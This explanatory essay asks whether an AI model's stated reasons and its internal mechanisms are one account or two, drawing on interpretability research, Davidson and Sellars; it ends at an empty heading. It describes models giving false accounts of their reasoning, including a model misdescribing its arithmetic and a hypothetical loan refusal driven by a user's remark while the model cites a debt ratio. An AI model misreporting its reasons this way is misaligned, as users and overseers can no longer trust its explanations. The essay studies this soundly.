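# Whether the reasons an AI model gives and its internal computations are one account or two linked ones

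## Stated reasons and internal computations

Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. People often ask a model why it gave an answer, and it replies in ordinary words, for example that the train is better because the flight leaves too early. People explain one another in the same way, by citing beliefs, goals and reasons. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, and it can more plainly be called reason-talk. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks work on the inside. Its researchers explain the same outputs by looking for the internal quantities that led to them and altering those quantities to see what changes. This produces a mechanistic description, an account of an output in terms of a network's internal activity and its causal effects.

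Some outputs can be explained both by reasons and by internal computations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined to answer one about a "Michael Batkin". The explanation by reasons is that the model declined because it did not know who Batkin was. For the computational explanation, the researchers found two groups of internal components. One is active by default and leads the model to state that it lacks information. The other responds to familiar names and suppresses the first. Only Jordan's name activated the second group. When the researchers switched that group on manually for the question about Batkin, the model claimed quite consistently that he plays chess.

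Both explanations of the refusal seem right, but it is unclear how they relate. "It did not know who he was" and "nothing suppressed the default" may be one account in two vocabularies. They may instead be two accounts, with the mechanistic one supplying new concepts that people can map onto the old ones although the meanings differ. To answer this, we need a clearer understanding of both explanations. The reason a model gives may also be false, which is a separate problem that needs care.

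### From text to a next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how the network processes each token. The network turns the token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about its position in the text. This vector begins a "residual stream" that runs through every layer. Each token position has its own stream. At each layer, attention components move information between positions, and components called multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position. Both read from the stream and write their results back into it. At the end, the network uses the last vector to give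 every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The numbers the network computes during this process are called its activations.

A model produces a verdict and its explanation through the same loop, one token at a time. After writing "Declined", it goes on to write "because the debt is too high", and each of those tokens comes from a new pass through the network with "Declined" already in the text. The later passes can draw on activations from the earlier ones, so the reason may well reflect what produced the verdict, but nothing in the design guarantees that it does.

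Activations are hard to read because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things; networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that each stand for one concept a person can recognise. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's report, trained a substitute network with 30 million features to stand in for the perceptron neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles: nobody sees them directly, and researchers posit them to explain what they do see. (The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the picture of the world that science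 builds in this way the scientific image, and contrasted it with the manifest image, the refined common-sense picture in which persons think, intend and give reasons.)

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word "feature" can mean either a component inside the model or the property in the world that the component represents. A "debt feature" might be a direction in the model's activation space, or it might be a person's debt. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. Mechanistic descriptions are about vehicles, though researchers nearly always name them after their contents.

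A circuit is a set of connected components, such as features, that together carry out a step of a model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues had a model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the circuit they traced, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the idea of a capital to make "Austin" a more likely output. A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

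Finding a feature with a suggestive label does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use it. To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers change one internal quantity, hold the rest fixed as far as they can, and check whether the output changes. The crudest such intervention, ablation, disables a component. Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". In a third run, again on the Germany sentence, the researcher replaces one component's activations with those stored from the France sentence. If the output moves towards "Paris", that component carries information about the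 country, and the model uses it to answer. In a similar experiment on the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

That is good evidence that the Texas step was real. But the method has wide gaps. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network reproduces the original only approximately, and even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort to analyze. It is also unclear which set of features is the right one. The same method yields fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones, depending on the researchers' settings. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide up a network, and would judge a division by how well it serves explanation, prediction and control.

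### The loan case

Suppose a user asks a model whether to grant a loan to an applicant who earns 4,000 a month and pays 2,080 a month toward debt. Debt payments take 52% of the applicant's income, and the lender's limit is 40%. The user also remarks, "I would decline this one." The model declines the loan and writes that the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is over the limit. This explanation is the model's stated reason, meaning the reason it gives in words for its output.

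There are three versions of the story. In version A the ratio drove the output. In version B the remark did. In version C both did. The conversation reads exactly the same in all three, so nobody could tell them apart by studying the text. They differ in what would have happened otherwise. Suppose someone reruns the case with the remark deleted, or with the debt payments cut to 1,200, which is 30% of income:

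| Debt payments | Remark | Version A | Version B | Version C, both needed | Version C, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,080 (52%) | present | declines | declines | declines | declines |
| 2,080 (52%) | absent | declines | approves | approves | declines |
| 1,200 (30%) | present | approves | declines | approves | declines |
| 1,200 (30%) | absent | approves | approves | approves | approves |

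Version C needs two columns because "both did" is ambiguous. It could mean that the ratio and the remark were each too weak to change the output alone, or that each was strong enough without the other. If either was enough, someone who removes only one at a time will see no change and may wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Real models also produce probabilities, so an edit would usually make a refusal more or less likely and would rarely reverse the answer completely, as it does in the table.

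### Three things called a reason

"What was the reason?" can mean at least three different things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes. A normative reason is a consideration that favours an act, a motivating reason is one in the light of which the agent acts, and an explanatory reason is whatever explains the act. The three differ in Shakespeare's *Othello*, where Othello kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she is unfaithful. He has no normative reason, because nothing favours killing her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. His belief that she is unfaithful explains the killing, and so can his jealousy, although jealousy is not a consideration he weighs.

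The three can also coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. A government may tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, which may be both a good reason for the tax and the government's own reason. But if some ministers hold shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the good reason may have had little to do with the decision.

In the loan case, a ratio of 52% against a limit of 40% favours declining in all three versions, and would do so even if the model had never processed the figures. So the quality of a stated reason is poor evidence that the model acted on it, and a well-trained model can presumably offer a good reason for almost any correct decision. The operative reason, the consideration that made the difference to the output, is the ratio in version A, the remark in version B and both together in version C. Explanatory reasons also include causes that neither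 the model nor any person took into account. For example, if the developers had trained the model on ratings from people who like agreement, that training would help to explain version B.

The philosopher Sandis describes a shopper drawn into a bakery by the smell of fresh bread. The smell motivates him to buy a loaf, but it is not his own reason for buying it. In Version B, the user's remark might have worked on the model in the same way, influencing the output without anything in the network treating it as a point in favour of declining. Or the model might have treated it as such a point, say as the opinion of somebody who knows the applicant. Some philosophers would call the remark a reason only in the second case. The definition of an operative reason covers both cases, because it is often very hard to tell which of them occurred in a language model. The ratio did not make the difference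 in either case, so the stated reason is false in both.

### Why "because" needs a cause

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued from the idea that a stated reason can be good, and available to the person, yet not be the reason the person acted. His paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) is reprinted almost unchanged in Davidson (2001), *Essays on Actions and Events*. According to the chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They held that giving someone's reason makes sense of the act by placing it in a familiar pattern. For example, we understand why a driver raised his arm when we learn that he was signalling a turn.

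Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of acts. On his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind (a wish, a sense of duty, a whim) and a belief that this act is of that kind. But a person can have such an attitude and belief, and still perform the act for a different reason. For example, a man who wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help may in fact exercise to please his doctor. Davidson's answer was that "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight" adds a causal claim to "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight": the reason caused the act. He argued largely by elimination. His opponents had offered no other account of the "because", and cause was the one notion that promised to provide one.

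He also gave an example that could be read as a human version of the loan case. Someone poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely but wrongly believe that the kinder motive caused the act.

Two of the objections that Davidson answered also matter for models. The first was that a reason redescribes the act ("he was signalling") and so cannot be a separate cause of it. Davidson replied that people often describe events by their causes. Someone who calls an injury a burn, for example, is saying what caused it. The second objection was that causes require laws, and no strict law connects a given desire to a given act. Davidson agreed that there are no such laws but denied that this prevents reasons from being causes. Someone who sees a rock hit a window knows why the window broke without knowing a law that predicts which blows will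 break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it need not contain the words "rock" or "window".

Davidson's paper made the causal view dominant, but he noted that his two conditions were not jointly sufficient for acting for a reason. The reason must also cause the act in the right way. In the loan case, the debt might cause the refusal in the wrong way, for example because the figure 2,080 resembles figures from refused applications in the model's training data, with the income playing no part. Raising the income to 8,000 would reveal this, because the model would still decline even though the ratio had fallen to 26%. The debt would then be a cause of the refusal, but "the ratio was over the limit" would still be false as an explanation of it.

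All this was meant for people, who have attitudes and beliefs if anything does. Whether a language model has them is disputed, but the point about "because" holds even if it doesn't. The model had two considerations available, and either could have led it to refuse. The sentence "it declined because of the ratio" is true only if the ratio helped produce the refusal.

### Considerations and procedures

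Some of the best-known evidence that models misdescribe themselves concerns how they calculate, rather than which considerations they weigh. In research reported by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the network, one path of computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own.

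"I carried the 1" describes a procedure, and the network followed a different one. "The debt is too high" cites a consideration, the fact that counted, and leaves open how the network arrived at it or weighed it. Suppose that in version A the network never performs a division. One path represents debt as roughly half of income, another represents half as well over the limit, and together they favour a refusal. The stated reason is still true, but "I divided 2,080 by 4,000 and compared the result with 40%" would be a false description of the same computation.

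So finding that a model misreports its procedures does not by itself cast doubt on the considerations it cites. But the two kinds of report are not wholly independent. If the ratio made the difference, something in the network must have varied with the ratio, or with a close stand-in for it, and affected the output. Citing a consideration implies little else about the model's internals.

A stated reason can be true without describing a model's intermediate steps, but researchers' standards for a good explanation do not always allow for this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate the reason for a model's prediction in its internal mechanisms, using "reason" to mean what explains the prediction. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, and hold that matching outputs are not enough. That is a sensible demand on someone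 who claims to have found the model's procedure. But a stated reason such as "The debt is too high" contains no intermediate steps, so it would fail the test even when it is true. The faithfulness of a stated reason has to be defined more loosely, as the degree to which it matches what produced the output.

### Whether a reason is true, and what a true one is

The refusal raises two questions that discussions of AI often treat as one. The first is whether the stated reason is true. It is true in version A and false in version B. In version C, it is true if the sentence means that the ratio was a reason, but false if it means that the ratio was the only reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same ambiguity in talk of a person's "reason". Someone may vacuum early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour,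 but mention only the lack of time.

The other question is how a true reason-explanation relates to the mechanism. "It declined because the ratio was over the limit" may be the same account as the one in terms of features and circuits, or a different account linked to it. Knowing whether the explanation is true does not settle this. In version B, the model's own explanation is false, but another in the same vocabulary is true, namely that it declined because the user said they would. That explanation must also relate somehow to the mechanism. Evidence that models often misstate their reasons is therefore not evidence that they have none, just as people who deceive themselves about their motives still have motives.

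A true stated reason also doesn't show that reasons and mechanisms are the same thing. Davidson illustrated the point with a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but no law of nature mentions newspapers. He thought the laws behind human action might likewise classify events in neurological, chemical or physical terms. A reason-explanation can therefore be a true causal claim even when the science behind it uses none of its concepts. This leaves open how the two sets of concepts are connected.

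No activation could be identical with the fact that the applicant's debt takes 52% of income, because that is a fact about the applicant. Philosophers have a parallel dispute about people. Followers of Davidson take a reason to be a state of mind, such as believing that it is raining, whereas Jonathan Dancy and others take it to be what one believes, in this case the rain itself. Anyone who says that a reason *is* a pattern in the network has to mean the model's representation of the ratio, not the ratio itself. With that proviso, there are five answers to consider.

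- The identity thesis holds that a true reason-explanation and the right mechanistic description pick out the same state or process.
- Realisation makes the reason a role and the mechanism whatever fills it, as a piece of wood may fill the role of a chess king.
- According to the succession view, mechanistic concepts take over the work of reason-talk without having the same meaning, so that one can map the old concepts onto the new but not equate them.
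- Eliminativists claim that words such as "reason" and "belief" name nothing in the model, and would drop them without putting successors in their place.
- Defenders of independence say that what makes reason-talk true is the model's behaviour, or the norms by which people judge it, so that findings about circuits could neither confirm a reason nor replace it.

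## Sellars on the manifest and scientific images

In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked how reasons relate to mechanisms in people. He thought philosophers faced two pictures of human beings, both public and seemingly complete, which he called the manifest image and the scientific image. He thought their task was to hold the two together, as a pair of eyes fuses two views of a landscape into one. By "image" he meant a conception, which may well be true. Each image is also an idealisation, so nobody's actual outlook matches either exactly.

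### The two images

The manifest image is the framework in which people first became aware of themselves as people. It contains animals, rivers and stones, but persons are its primary objects. Sellars explained this by imagining an earlier, "original" image in which every object was a person. A wind that blew down a house had either decided to do so or acted thoughtlessly, and someone might have persuaded it not to. People gradually dropped these implications. They first treated the wind as acting from habit and impulse, and later said that it "did" things only as a figure of speech. Sellars thought such reduced language was harmless, so people could speak of an earthworm's "habits" as long as they didn't assume these were the same sort of thing as a person's. Similarly, "the model declined" may imply everything about the model that "declined" would imply about a person, or only part of it.

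People refine the manifest image by careful observation and statistics. For example, somebody who notices that litmus paper turns red in acid, and confirms it in repeated trials, is still working within it. So is a psychologist who uses the ordinary words for thoughts and feelings but tests every claim against behaviour, treating what people say about themselves as evidence rather than simply agreeing with it. Sellars thought that "I have a toothache" is almost certain to be true when someone says it, and "I don't hate my brother" considerably less so. So people could doubt a stated reason, and check it, before any science of the brain existed.

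Sellars defined the manifest image to exclude postulating things nobody can perceive to explain the things people do perceive. A chemist who explains the litmus paper's color by how its molecules absorb and emit light has moved to the scientific image. Sellars admitted that "postulational" or "theoretical" would have been a better name for that image. He also admitted that correlation and postulation have always developed together, since theories suggest new correlations to look for and correlations prompt new theories. A purely correlational science is therefore a fiction, but he found it useful for showing what postulation adds.

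Sellars's distinction places even rigorous behavioral tests of language models in the manifest image. Someone who reruns the loan case without the user's remark and records the new answer is finding a correlation. Sellars called the properties that such tests reveal "iffy" because they concern what would happen if something else did. The table of versions A, B and C lists only iffy properties, so it belongs to the manifest image. The researcher moves to the scientific image by positing features inside the network to explain the pattern.

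The scientific image combines many sciences. A physicist describes a human being as a swirl of particles and fields, while a biochemist or a physiologist describes the same person differently. Sellars expected these descriptions to fit together without much trouble. A biochemical compound, for example, is a complex pattern of subatomic particles. He took this identity to mean that one theoretical framework could replace two. The sciences would remain distinct, with their own instruments and procedures, and discovering the laws that such complex patterns obey might still require biochemical methods.

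The manifest image is harder to reconcile with the scientific image. Scientists depend on the manifest image because they build their theories on what they observe in the everyday world. But the finished scientific image is supposed to be complete, and anyone who accepts that must regard the manifest image as a useful but inadequate likeness of what there is. A defender of the manifest image can reply that scientists would then be rejecting the foundation of their own theories.

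### The pink ice cube

Sellars approached the conflict through physical objects, where it first arose. Early modern scientists proposed that the things around us consist of particles that have no colour. He considered three ways of relating the coloured objects to the colourless particles:

- On the *system view*, a manifest object is a system of particles, in the simple sense in which a forest is a number of trees.
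- On the *tool view*, manifest objects are what really exists. Particles are symbols that help people find their way around, like the devices people roll across a map to measure distances.
- On the *appearance view*, manifest objects are how systems of particles appear to human minds.

These names are not Sellars's. The system view looks like common sense, and it is easy to defend against the objection that particles lack properties that whole objects have. For example, no part of a ladder is a ladder, yet for pieces of wood to be a ladder is just for them to have certain shapes and be joined in certain ways.

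Sellars thought that a pink ice cube could not be a system of colourless particles in the way that a ladder is a system of rungs and a frame. The cube looks pink through and through, and every region of the pink, however small, is itself pink. He relied on the principle that every property of a system consists of the properties of its parts and the relations between them. The cube's pinkness does not seem to consist of the properties of colourless particles and the relations between them.

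Sellars said that he was not defending this principle and that it needed a defence. One can keep the system view by rejecting the principle, or by holding that the smoothness of the pink is only a fact about how the cube looks.

Sellars also rejected the tool view, though the essay contains little argument against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* supplies the reasoning from his other work. A simple law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas works well in most conditions but fails in extreme ones. The theory of molecules explains both why the law works and where it fails. Sellars held that a good reason to accept such a theory is also a good reason to believe that the things it postulates exist.

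That leaves the appearance view, which Sellars adopted. One objection, inspired by the British philosopher G. E. Moore, is that we know there are chairs, and chairs have colours, so coloured things exist. Sellars replied that this argument assumes the manifest framework and so cannot support it. He was questioning whether the whole framework of coloured objects is the best account of what there is, rather than correcting a belief about chairs.

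A better objection is that people get around in the world very well by thinking in terms of coloured objects, which suggests that the framework is accurate. Sellars granted that this has some force, but he thought science could explain the success because manifest objects and their scientific counterparts are similar enough in structure. The same reply applies to language models. If people predict a model's answers well by citing its reasons, this is some evidence that the network's internal structure resembles that of the reasons, but it does not show that the network contains the reasons themselves.

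### Thoughts and sensations

If the ice cube is an appearance, there must be minds to which it appears, and minds might also turn out to be systems of particles. Descartes denied this because he did not think any brain process could resemble thinking closely enough to be a serious candidate for it. He could also have argued that people knew what thinking was before they suspected that the brain was involved, so thinking cannot be a brain process. Sellars pointed out that people also knew what physical objects were before they knew about particles. By the same argument, physical objects could not be systems of particles, yet Descartes was willing to say that they really are.

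A more difficult objection is that thoughts seem to have qualities that we notice by introspection, and a description of nerve cells would leave those qualities out. Replying that the qualities are only appearances, as one might say of the colour of the cube, does not help. Introspection is itself a kind of thinking, so the reply would only move the quality from one thought to another.

Sellars answered that we are aware of our thoughts as something like speech, not through any qualities they have. A novelist shows what a character is thinking by quoting the thoughts as if they were speech. Similarly, someone aware of thinking that it is cold outside knows that something is going on in them that the sentence "It is cold outside" would properly express, but learns nothing about what that something is made of.

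On this account, the concept of a thought is the concept of an inner episode that resembles speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* explains that the resemblance that matters is in meaning. The episode has something like the meaning of a spoken sentence, but it need not involve an inner sound or a hidden tongue. People have good reason to suppose that such episodes occur, because they often act intelligently in silence. An inner process resembling speech would also explain why there are many things a silent person would have said if asked. Sellars illustrated this elsewhere with a story about a man called Jones, who introduces thoughts as a theory to explain what his neighbours do.

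A concept formed by analogy can leave open what the thing it describes is made of. Suppose a doctor thinks of the cause of a disease as something like a colony of rabbits. It multiplies as rabbits do, but nobody can see it, and it causes symptoms and spreads from person to person. The doctor calls it "germs". When people later find bacilli under the microscope, the doctor's concept allows them to conclude that the germs are the bacilli.

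Sellars's other example was a chess game reported by telegraph from a foreign country. The reader sees "P-K3" and "P-QB3", the notation for two pawn moves, and thinks of players moving pawns and castling. But the pieces could have any shape or size, and the board could be vertical or badly distorted, as long as its squares kept the same connections. The reader knows that the pieces must be made of something, but conceives of them only as playing the same part in that game as familiar pieces play in ours.

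Sellars suggested that our concept of a thought is abstract in the same way. It concerns how thoughts relate to one another and to the situations in which they occur, and these relations resemble those among sentences in use. If the concept contains nothing more, a neural process could have the right relations, with no further quality left to explain. He concluded that nothing in principle prevents thinking from being a neural process. Identifying the two would even be more straightforward than identifying physical objects with systems of particles, because thoughts have no quality like pink to complicate the match.

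This does not work for sensations. We also conceive of them by analogy, but with the objects that normally cause them. A sensation of a blue triangle resembles the blue triangular surface the person sees, including in its blueness. A patch of blue divides endlessly into smaller patches of blue, whereas a group of neurons eventually divides into single neurons, which are not groups. Sellars therefore thought that the problem of the ice cube arose again in the brain. He speculated that a later science might replace particles with something continuous that could include sensory qualities.

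Sellars thought that if no such science arrived and sensations had to remain separate from the brain, we would probably have to separate thoughts from it too, because thoughts and sensations are so closely connected in perception. His conclusion about thoughts is therefore provisional, at least for human beings. This matters less for the loan case. The statement that a ratio was over a limit does not attribute any sensation to the model, so an account of it does not have to explain sensory qualities such as pink.

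Sellars said that two other analogies were just as decisive as the one between thought and speech. The first was between speech and what sophisticated computers can do, and the second was between computer circuits and the ways a brain might be organised. By linking speech to the brain, computers helped make it believable that something physical could have internal states that relate to one another as sentences do. Sellars described all this as more or less speculative, and he was not arguing that computers think. With a language model, the chain of analogies is shorter, because the circuits are themselves the thing to be explained and the output already consists of sentences. But fluent output does not show that the states inside the network relate to one another as sentences do, so researchers have to find out separately whether they do.

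### Testing the argument on version A

In version A of the loan case, the ratio caused the refusal, and the model's stated reason was true. On Sellars's account, for the model also to have *thought* that the ratio was over the limit, something in the network would have to play the same role as the sentence "The applicant's ratio is over the limit".

The role of that sentence is fairly rich. It follows from the applicant's payments and income together with the 40% limit. Together with the lender's rule, it supports a refusal. If the limit rises to 60%, it no longer follows. It also bears on other questions, such as how far the payments would have to fall. (The answer is to 1,600, a reduction of 480 a month.)

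Suppose researchers find an internal quantity that rises with the ratio, and the model approves the loan when they suppress it. They then have good evidence that the ratio made the difference. But the quantity might only make a refusal more likely. It might play no part when the user asks what payments would be acceptable, and stay just as high when the limit changes to 60%. It would then be a trigger that responds to heavy debt and plays only a small part of the sentence's role. If the same quantity fell when the limit rose, and also contributed to the answer of 1,600, it would be a much better candidate for the thought.

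Two separate paths in the network could fill the role together, just as an oddly constructed chess set could use two objects as one king. So if no single feature corresponds to the stated reason, that would not count against the identification.

The test also separates version A from version B, where the user's remark caused the refusal. In version B, the model can still write that the ratio is over the limit, and something in the network may represent this and help produce those words. But that state does not help produce the verdict. The state might therefore fill most of the role, and the stated reason would still be false.

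Sellars's argument helps with version A. It answers the complaint that an activation is a list of numbers and looks nothing like a reason, since a description of carved wood looks nothing like a description of castling either. But chess is a simpler case, because its rules settle completely what a king can do. Nobody has a complete list of what follows from the thought that a debt is too high, and a network may support some of these inferences and not others. Sellars asked only for relations "analogous" to those among sentences. Analogies come in degrees, so anyone who makes the all-or-nothing claim that the thought *is* the network's state still has to say how much of the thought's role the state must fill.

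### Persons and standards

In the last part of the essay, Sellars denied that identifying thoughts with neural processes would also account for the rest of the person. He considered the proposal that we could rebuild the concept of a person from the basic concepts of science, as we can in principle rebuild the concepts of biochemistry from those of physics. He thought a sufficiently complicated set of definitions could meet the objection that persons make free choices and physical systems do not. But he believed the proposal fails for another, strictly logical reason. He did not set out the proof, but offered what he called the essential clues.

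Sellars thought that when we say someone wanted to do one thing, thought it their duty to do another and was forced to do a third, we do more than describe them. To think of a being as a person is to think of it as tied to oneself by rights and duties, and so as a member of the same community. A community's principles are intentions that its members share, of the form "We shall do this kind of thing in that kind of situation." Someone who thinks such a thought is rehearsing an intention rather than classifying or explaining anything. No description of the members, however detailed, amounts to an intention, just as facts about what people do never amount to a statement of what they ought to do.

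Sellars therefore said that the framework of persons should be "joined" to the scientific image and did not need to be reconciled with it. We would keep the language of intentions and use scientific terms within it to describe our actions and circumstances. For example, a lender might intend to refuse people who are unlikely to repay, and use the best available science to identify them. The science would improve the description, but the intention would still have to come from the lender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why Sellars was unmoved by the proposal to replace reason-talk with neuroscience, although his work inspired some of the philosophers who made it. He thought reason-talk was for more than describing and explaining.

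The two halves of Sellars's position are hard to combine. He said that thoughts could be neural processes, but that persons answerable to standards could not be reconstructed from science. Earlier in the same essay, he had said that a being can think only if it can judge whether its own thoughts are correct, relevant and supported by evidence. On this view thinking itself involves standards, so a purely scientific description would seem to leave out something that makes a process a thought.

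The chess analogy hides the difficulty, because a piece's role can mean either how players in fact move it or how the rules allow them to move it. A player who pushes a bishop straight up the board breaks a rule but does not turn the bishop into a rook. A pattern of moves can be matched to a pattern of neural events, but it is much less clear that a rule can be.

DeVries (2012), in *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images*, asks how Sellars could call the scientific image complete and then add the language of intentions to it. Sellars thought that statements about what people ought to do could be true, and he explained truth itself as what one may correctly assert, which already involves a standard. DeVries shows that Sellars therefore could not answer that such statements are neither true nor false, so that science omits no truths by omitting them.

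DeVries also distinguishes describing an intention from expressing one. An observer can report that somebody intends to put things right, but only that person can express the intention by saying "I will make it right." Even a perfect description of everybody's intentions would not express any of them. He thinks Sellars would reply that the concept of a person is the concept of a role, so persons depend on more basic things. But he concludes that the need for the language of intentions complicates the claim that science is the final authority on what exists. Esfeld and Köstner (2022), in *Normative relations, mind points and social ontology*, go further. They start from Sellars's view that sensing something without concepts cannot give a person knowledge of it, and argue that this view leads to treating persons as primitive, which Sellars did not do.

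The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reading on which the two halves fit together better. On this reading, to attribute a thought to someone is partly to place it in a network of norms about what supports or rules out what, which Sellars called the space of reasons. It is also to say that the person has a system controlling their behaviour in which something like inference goes on. Scientists could identify the state of that system with a neural process, but the norms would still have to be joined to the scientific image. This seems the most charitable reading, but it makes the claim about thoughts narrower than it first sounds, because it covers only the state that plays the thought's role and not the standards by which people judge the thought.

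The same division appears in the loan case. Suppose the model had approved the applicant at a ratio of 52%. Researchers could describe that computation as completely as they could describe a refusal, but the lender would call the approval a mistake because the limit was 40%. The lender need not think of the model as a person to say this. Sellars noted that dogs ought to come when their owners call, although dogs do not follow this as a rule. The owners recognise the rule and train the dogs to fit it. Developers can train a model to fit lending limits in the same way. "It declined because the ratio was over the limit" may state what caused the refusal and may also imply that the refusal was correct. The cause could be identical with a state of the network, but whether the refusal was correct depends on a limit that the lender set.

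## Identity, realisation and successor concepts

If the cause of the refusal in version A might be identical with a state of the network, it matters what "identical" rules out. People say that lightning is really an electric discharge, that a chess king is really a piece of wood, and that Newton's mass is really Einstein's, but these are different kinds of claim. The same piece of wood could have served as a pawn, and some of what Newton believed about mass is false. Philosophers distinguish several such relations, and there is usually a test for telling similar ones apart.

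### Identity

If a and b are the same thing, they have all the same properties. This principle is half of what philosophers call Leibniz's law. It makes identity claims easy to refute, because a single property that a has and b lacks is enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* gives the example of a professor of anatomy who is also dean of the medical school. If the professor hiccups in lectures, so does the dean. A visitor might know that the professor hiccups without knowing that the dean does, but that doesn't make them two people. What someone knows about a thing depends on how they think of it, so philosophers commonly ignore such knowledge when they test for identity. Similarly, a user may know that a model declined because of the ratio without knowing anything about features, even if the reason is a pattern of features.

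The philosopher U. T. Place, who revived the identity theory of mind in the 1950s, argued that lightning is a motion of electric charges, even though the two terms differ in meaning and people find out about lightning by looking and about charges by theory and experiment. His colleague J. J. C. Smart accepted the odd consequences of identity. If a sensation is a brain process, and that process is circular and between someone's ears, then so is the sensation. Likewise, if a model's taking the ratio to be over the limit is a pattern of activity in the network's twentieth layer, then the twentieth layer is where the model takes the ratio to be over the limit. People don't talk this way, but they developed the language of reasons before there were networks with layers to describe.

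Identity claims can concern types (kinds) or tokens (individual occurrences, such as single events). The telegram "love and love and love" contains two word types and five word tokens. Type identity is the claim that declining because of the ratio is always the same kind of internal state. Token identity is the weaker claim that this episode of declining, in this conversation, is this computation. Davidson accepted only token identity.

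In a second case, the same model declines the same applicant for the same reason, but in a French conversation. If the internal state is of a different kind, type identity fails, although each refusal may still be identical with its own computation. How different two states must be to count as different kinds is partly a matter of choice. The encyclopedia gives the example of hedges clipped into peacocks, which have the same shape but different arrangements of twigs. So type identity might hold for one model, or for a family of models with similar training, but fail for language models in general.

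### Bridge laws and the gas in the box

Scientists also relate whole theories to each other. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel treated reduction as a kind of deduction, in which a newer theory reduces an older one if the older theory's laws follow from it. But if the older theory describes temperature and the newer one describes only molecules, no law about temperature can follow in any interesting way without an added premise that connects the two vocabularies. Such premises are called bridge laws.

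The standard example is a gas in a box. Let the box be a cube with sides of length L, containing N molecules of mass m. A molecule moving towards one wall at speed v bounces back, which changes its momentum by 2mv. It returns to that wall after a time 2L/v, so on average it exerts a force of mv²/L. Adding up the molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives the pressure P. Since the molecules move equally in three directions, only a third of their total squared speed counts towards any one wall. With V for the volume of the box, the result is:

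PV = (2/3) × N × (mean kinetic energy of a molecule)

This is pure mechanics, with no temperature in it. The older gas law says that PV = NkT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The older law follows if one adds a bridge law:

mean kinetic energy = (3/2)kT

At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule.

A bridge law may state an identity, or it may state only that two different quantities always rise and fall together, as a falling barometer goes with a coming storm. One way to tell which is to ask whether the connection needs explaining. It makes sense to ask why barometers fall before storms, but not why the dean and the professor always arrive together once one knows that they are the same person. The philosopher Herbert Feigl complained that merely correlating sensations with brain processes leaves laws that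 "dangle" from the rest of science, with nothing to explain them. Researchers who find an internal quantity that is high whenever a model cites an applicant's debt have, at first, only an unexplained correlation of this kind.

The gas example is imperfect because the older theory was partly wrong. The derivation of its gas law assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. For a mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, that law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar, while a standard equation that accounts for the size and attraction of the molecules gives about 22.4 bar. Another of the older theory's laws was that the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never decreases. Under the molecular theory, entropy can decrease, though this is extremely improbable for anything as large as a roomful of air.

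So the newer theory implies a corrected theory that closely resembles the older one. The bridge law needs care too, because it covers only the movement of molecules from place to place, and many molecules also spin. Radiation in an empty oven has a temperature even with no molecules present. The encyclopedia therefore calls "heat is molecular motion" not quite true.

### Realisation

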